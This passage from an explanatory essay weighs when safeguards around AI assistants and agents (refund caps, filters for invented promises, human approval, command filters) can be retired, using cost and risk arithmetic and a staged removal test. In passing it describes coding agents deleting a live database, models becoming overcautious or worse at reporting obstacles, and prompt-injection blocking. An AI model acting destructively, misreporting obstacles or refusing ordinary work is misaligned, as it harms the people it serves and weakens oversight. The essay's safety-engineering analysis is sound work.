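If the failure rate falls to a tenth while use grows twentyfold, the number of failures doubles. Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm, where Mengesha and colleagues estimated that bad responses became a smaller share of conversations but grew in number.

A team that trusts its model more will often let it do more. If the shop also raises the assistant's refund limit from $200 to $1,000, the most those failures could cost in a day rises from $2,000 to $20,000. The shop could then lose more with the better model, because it responded to the improvement by using the assistant more widely and giving it more authority.

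Failures can also happen at the same time. If an update from the provider makes the model misread a phrase in the returns policy, every customer who asks about that phrase may get the same wrong answer within the hour. Fifty phone agents who misremember the policy will mostly make different mistakes on different days.

The best reply to this is that the benefits also grow with use. Twenty failures among 20,000 customers is a much lower failure rate than ten among 1,000, and the shop should compare that rate with its staff's past record. If phone agents got 2% of cases wrong, a customer is far safer with the new assistant, and the shop would be foolish to withdraw it because the total number of failures had risen.

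This reply is convincing for failures of limited size, such as a wrong refund of $40. It works less well where a single failure could ruin the company. Imagine a firm whose coding agents carry out 500 tasks a day with access to live data, and suppose that one task in 100,000 deletes the database. The firm runs 182,500 tasks a year, so it should expect about 1.8 deletions, and the chance of at least one is

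1 − e^(−1.825) ≈ 84%

A model that was ten times safer would reduce the chance to about 17% a year. Few owners would accept that risk for the only copy of their customers' bookings. If they had a separate backup the agent could not reach, recovering from the same event might take an afternoon, and they could accept a much higher rate. The tolerable failure rate therefore depends on how much damage the rest of the system allows each failure to do.

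### What safeguards cost

The fourth premise is true, and teams that ignore it will build products that people don't enjoy using. Safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing that OpenAI's service needs, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure is for a provider, and an application team's monitoring may add much more or much less.

The shop can estimate its own cost from published prices. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to Artificial Analysis. A filter that used it to read 2,000 tokens of each conversation and write a verdict of 50 tokens would cost

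2,000 × $0.000002 + 50 × $0.00001 = $0.0045

That comes to $90 for 20,000 conversations, or more if the model reasons at length first. If only 1,000 of them concern refunds and the filter checks only those, it costs $4.50 a day. Top-end prices have also fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement that may make a filter less necessary has also made it cheaper to run.

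The greater drawback of application safeguards is usually that they refuse legitimate requests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness, and finds that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, for example, the code checks that blocked most prompt injections also stopped the agent from finishing some ordinary tasks. But providers' safeguards also refuse legitimate requests, and the application team has less control over those safeguards.

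A stronger argument for removing filters is that, as a model improves, a filter raises fewer correct alarms but about as many false ones. Suppose the shop's earlier filter, which raised 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones a day, looks for invented promises that cost the shop $40 each. Suppose also that staff paid $25 an hour spend two minutes on each alarm.

| | Old model | New model, ten times better |
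|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations a day | 20 | 2 |
| Correct alarms a day | 18 | About 2 |
| False alarms a day | About 200 | About 200 |
| Loss avoided | $720 | $72 |
| Staff time | $182 | $168 |

The filter saves the shop $538 a day with the old model, before the cost of running the filter, but loses $96 a day with the new one. The shop should therefore improve the filter or switch it off.

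By contrast, better models do not weaken the case for the daily cap on refunds, because the cap has almost no drawback on days when refunds stay below it. It can cause problems if sales grow and nobody raises it, but that is a reason to review the amount rather than remove the cap.

### Which safeguards can be retired

Most safeguards compensate for a weakness of the model, enforce who may do what, or limit the damage when something goes wrong. Better models weaken the case mainly for the first kind. A simple way to tell whether a safeguard will still be needed is to ask whether a business would keep the rule for its best human employee. Shops set refund limits even for excellent cashiers, and banks do not give trusted tellers access to every account.

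| Safeguard | Purpose | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Restating earlier limits whenever the customer changes her request | Compensates for a model that loses track | May become unnecessary |
| Filter for invented promises | Compensates for fabrication | May cost more than it saves |
| Refunds only to the original card | Enforces authority | None |
| Staff approval above $200 | Enforces authority and catches mistakes | The shop may raise the amount, but someone must still own the decision |
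| Daily cap on refunds | Limits damage | None |
| One-hour delay before payment | Limits damage | None, although a better way to recover money could replace it |

Applications may no longer need the safeguard against a model losing track of its task. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and dropped the original request or its limits, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of them. A team that wrote long reminders for an earlier model should check whether they still help, because old reminders take up space in the prompt and some may make a newer model overcautious.

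Anthropic relaxed a safeguard on the basis of measurements when it made auto mode, a filter that stops dangerous commands, the default in place of human approval. The filter had stopped far more dangerous commands than human approval did. Anthropic kept human review for high-stakes changes, so the case does not show that a better model could do without the filter or human review.

OpenAI had to add instructions to Codex for GPT-6.2 because the new model was better at many tasks but worse at reporting obstacles. A team should expect to add some workarounds with each new model as well as delete some.

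### How to test a removal

A safeguard that has blocked nothing for six months may be useless, or it may protect against a failure that happens once a year. The team can't tell which by counting alarms. They first have to write down which failure the safeguard is meant to stop and how much harm that failure could do at worst. If nobody remembers why the safeguard is there, its original code or an old incident report may explain it.

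The shop could then test the removal of its filter for invented promises in five steps:

1. **Set the limit in advance.** The shop might accept one invented promise in 1,000 conversations, provided that no promise can trigger a payment above $200.
2. **Replay past conversations with the new model, with and without the filter.** The set should include the conversations that led the shop to add the filter, as well as a random sample.
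3. **Check that the test can detect failure.** The old model, without the filter, should still invent promises in the replay.
4. **Run the filter silently for a small, random share of customers.** It records what it would have blocked but no longer blocks it. Staff read a sample of the other conversations too, because the filter misses some promises.
5. **Expand in stages and keep the switch.** The developer on call should be able to turn the filter back on within minutes.

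By the rule of three, the shop needs 3,000 conversations without an invented promise in the fourth step to rule out a rate above its limit. If the new model's true rate is one invented promise in 10,000 conversations, there is about a 74% chance that 3,000 conversations will contain none. A single failure would not prove the shop needs the filter, but the shop would have to collect more conversations before deciding.

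Testing safeguards by removing them one at a time can give a misleading result. Suppose the filter and a separate comparison with the returns policy both catch the same 80 invented promises a month. If the shop switches off only the filter, the comparison still catches all 80, so the filter looks useless. If it switches off only the comparison, the comparison looks useless for the same reason. If the team then removed both, 80 invented promises a month would reach customers. The team should test the combination of safeguards it intends to keep.

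The order in which a team removes safeguards also matters. A cap on refunds limits how much money the shop loses if it is wrong about the filter, so the shop should keep the cap while it experiments. A team that removes its limits on damage first, perhaps because they never seem to do anything, makes every later experiment more dangerous.

Some safeguards should not be tested by removing them. For example, removing the rule that refunds go only to the original card could let thieves redirect refunds to their own cards. The shop can instead keep the rule on and count how often it blocks the model from paying a different card. A falling count would suggest that the model has improved, but the rule is so easy to keep that removing it still wouldn't be worthwhile.

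The result also applies only to the model the team tested. A team that stopped checking its agents' reports after good results with GPT-6 Astra would have had to rerun the test for GPT-6.2 Astra, and might have had to restore the check. The code for a retired safeguard is therefore worth keeping, along with the conversations that showed it was safe to remove.
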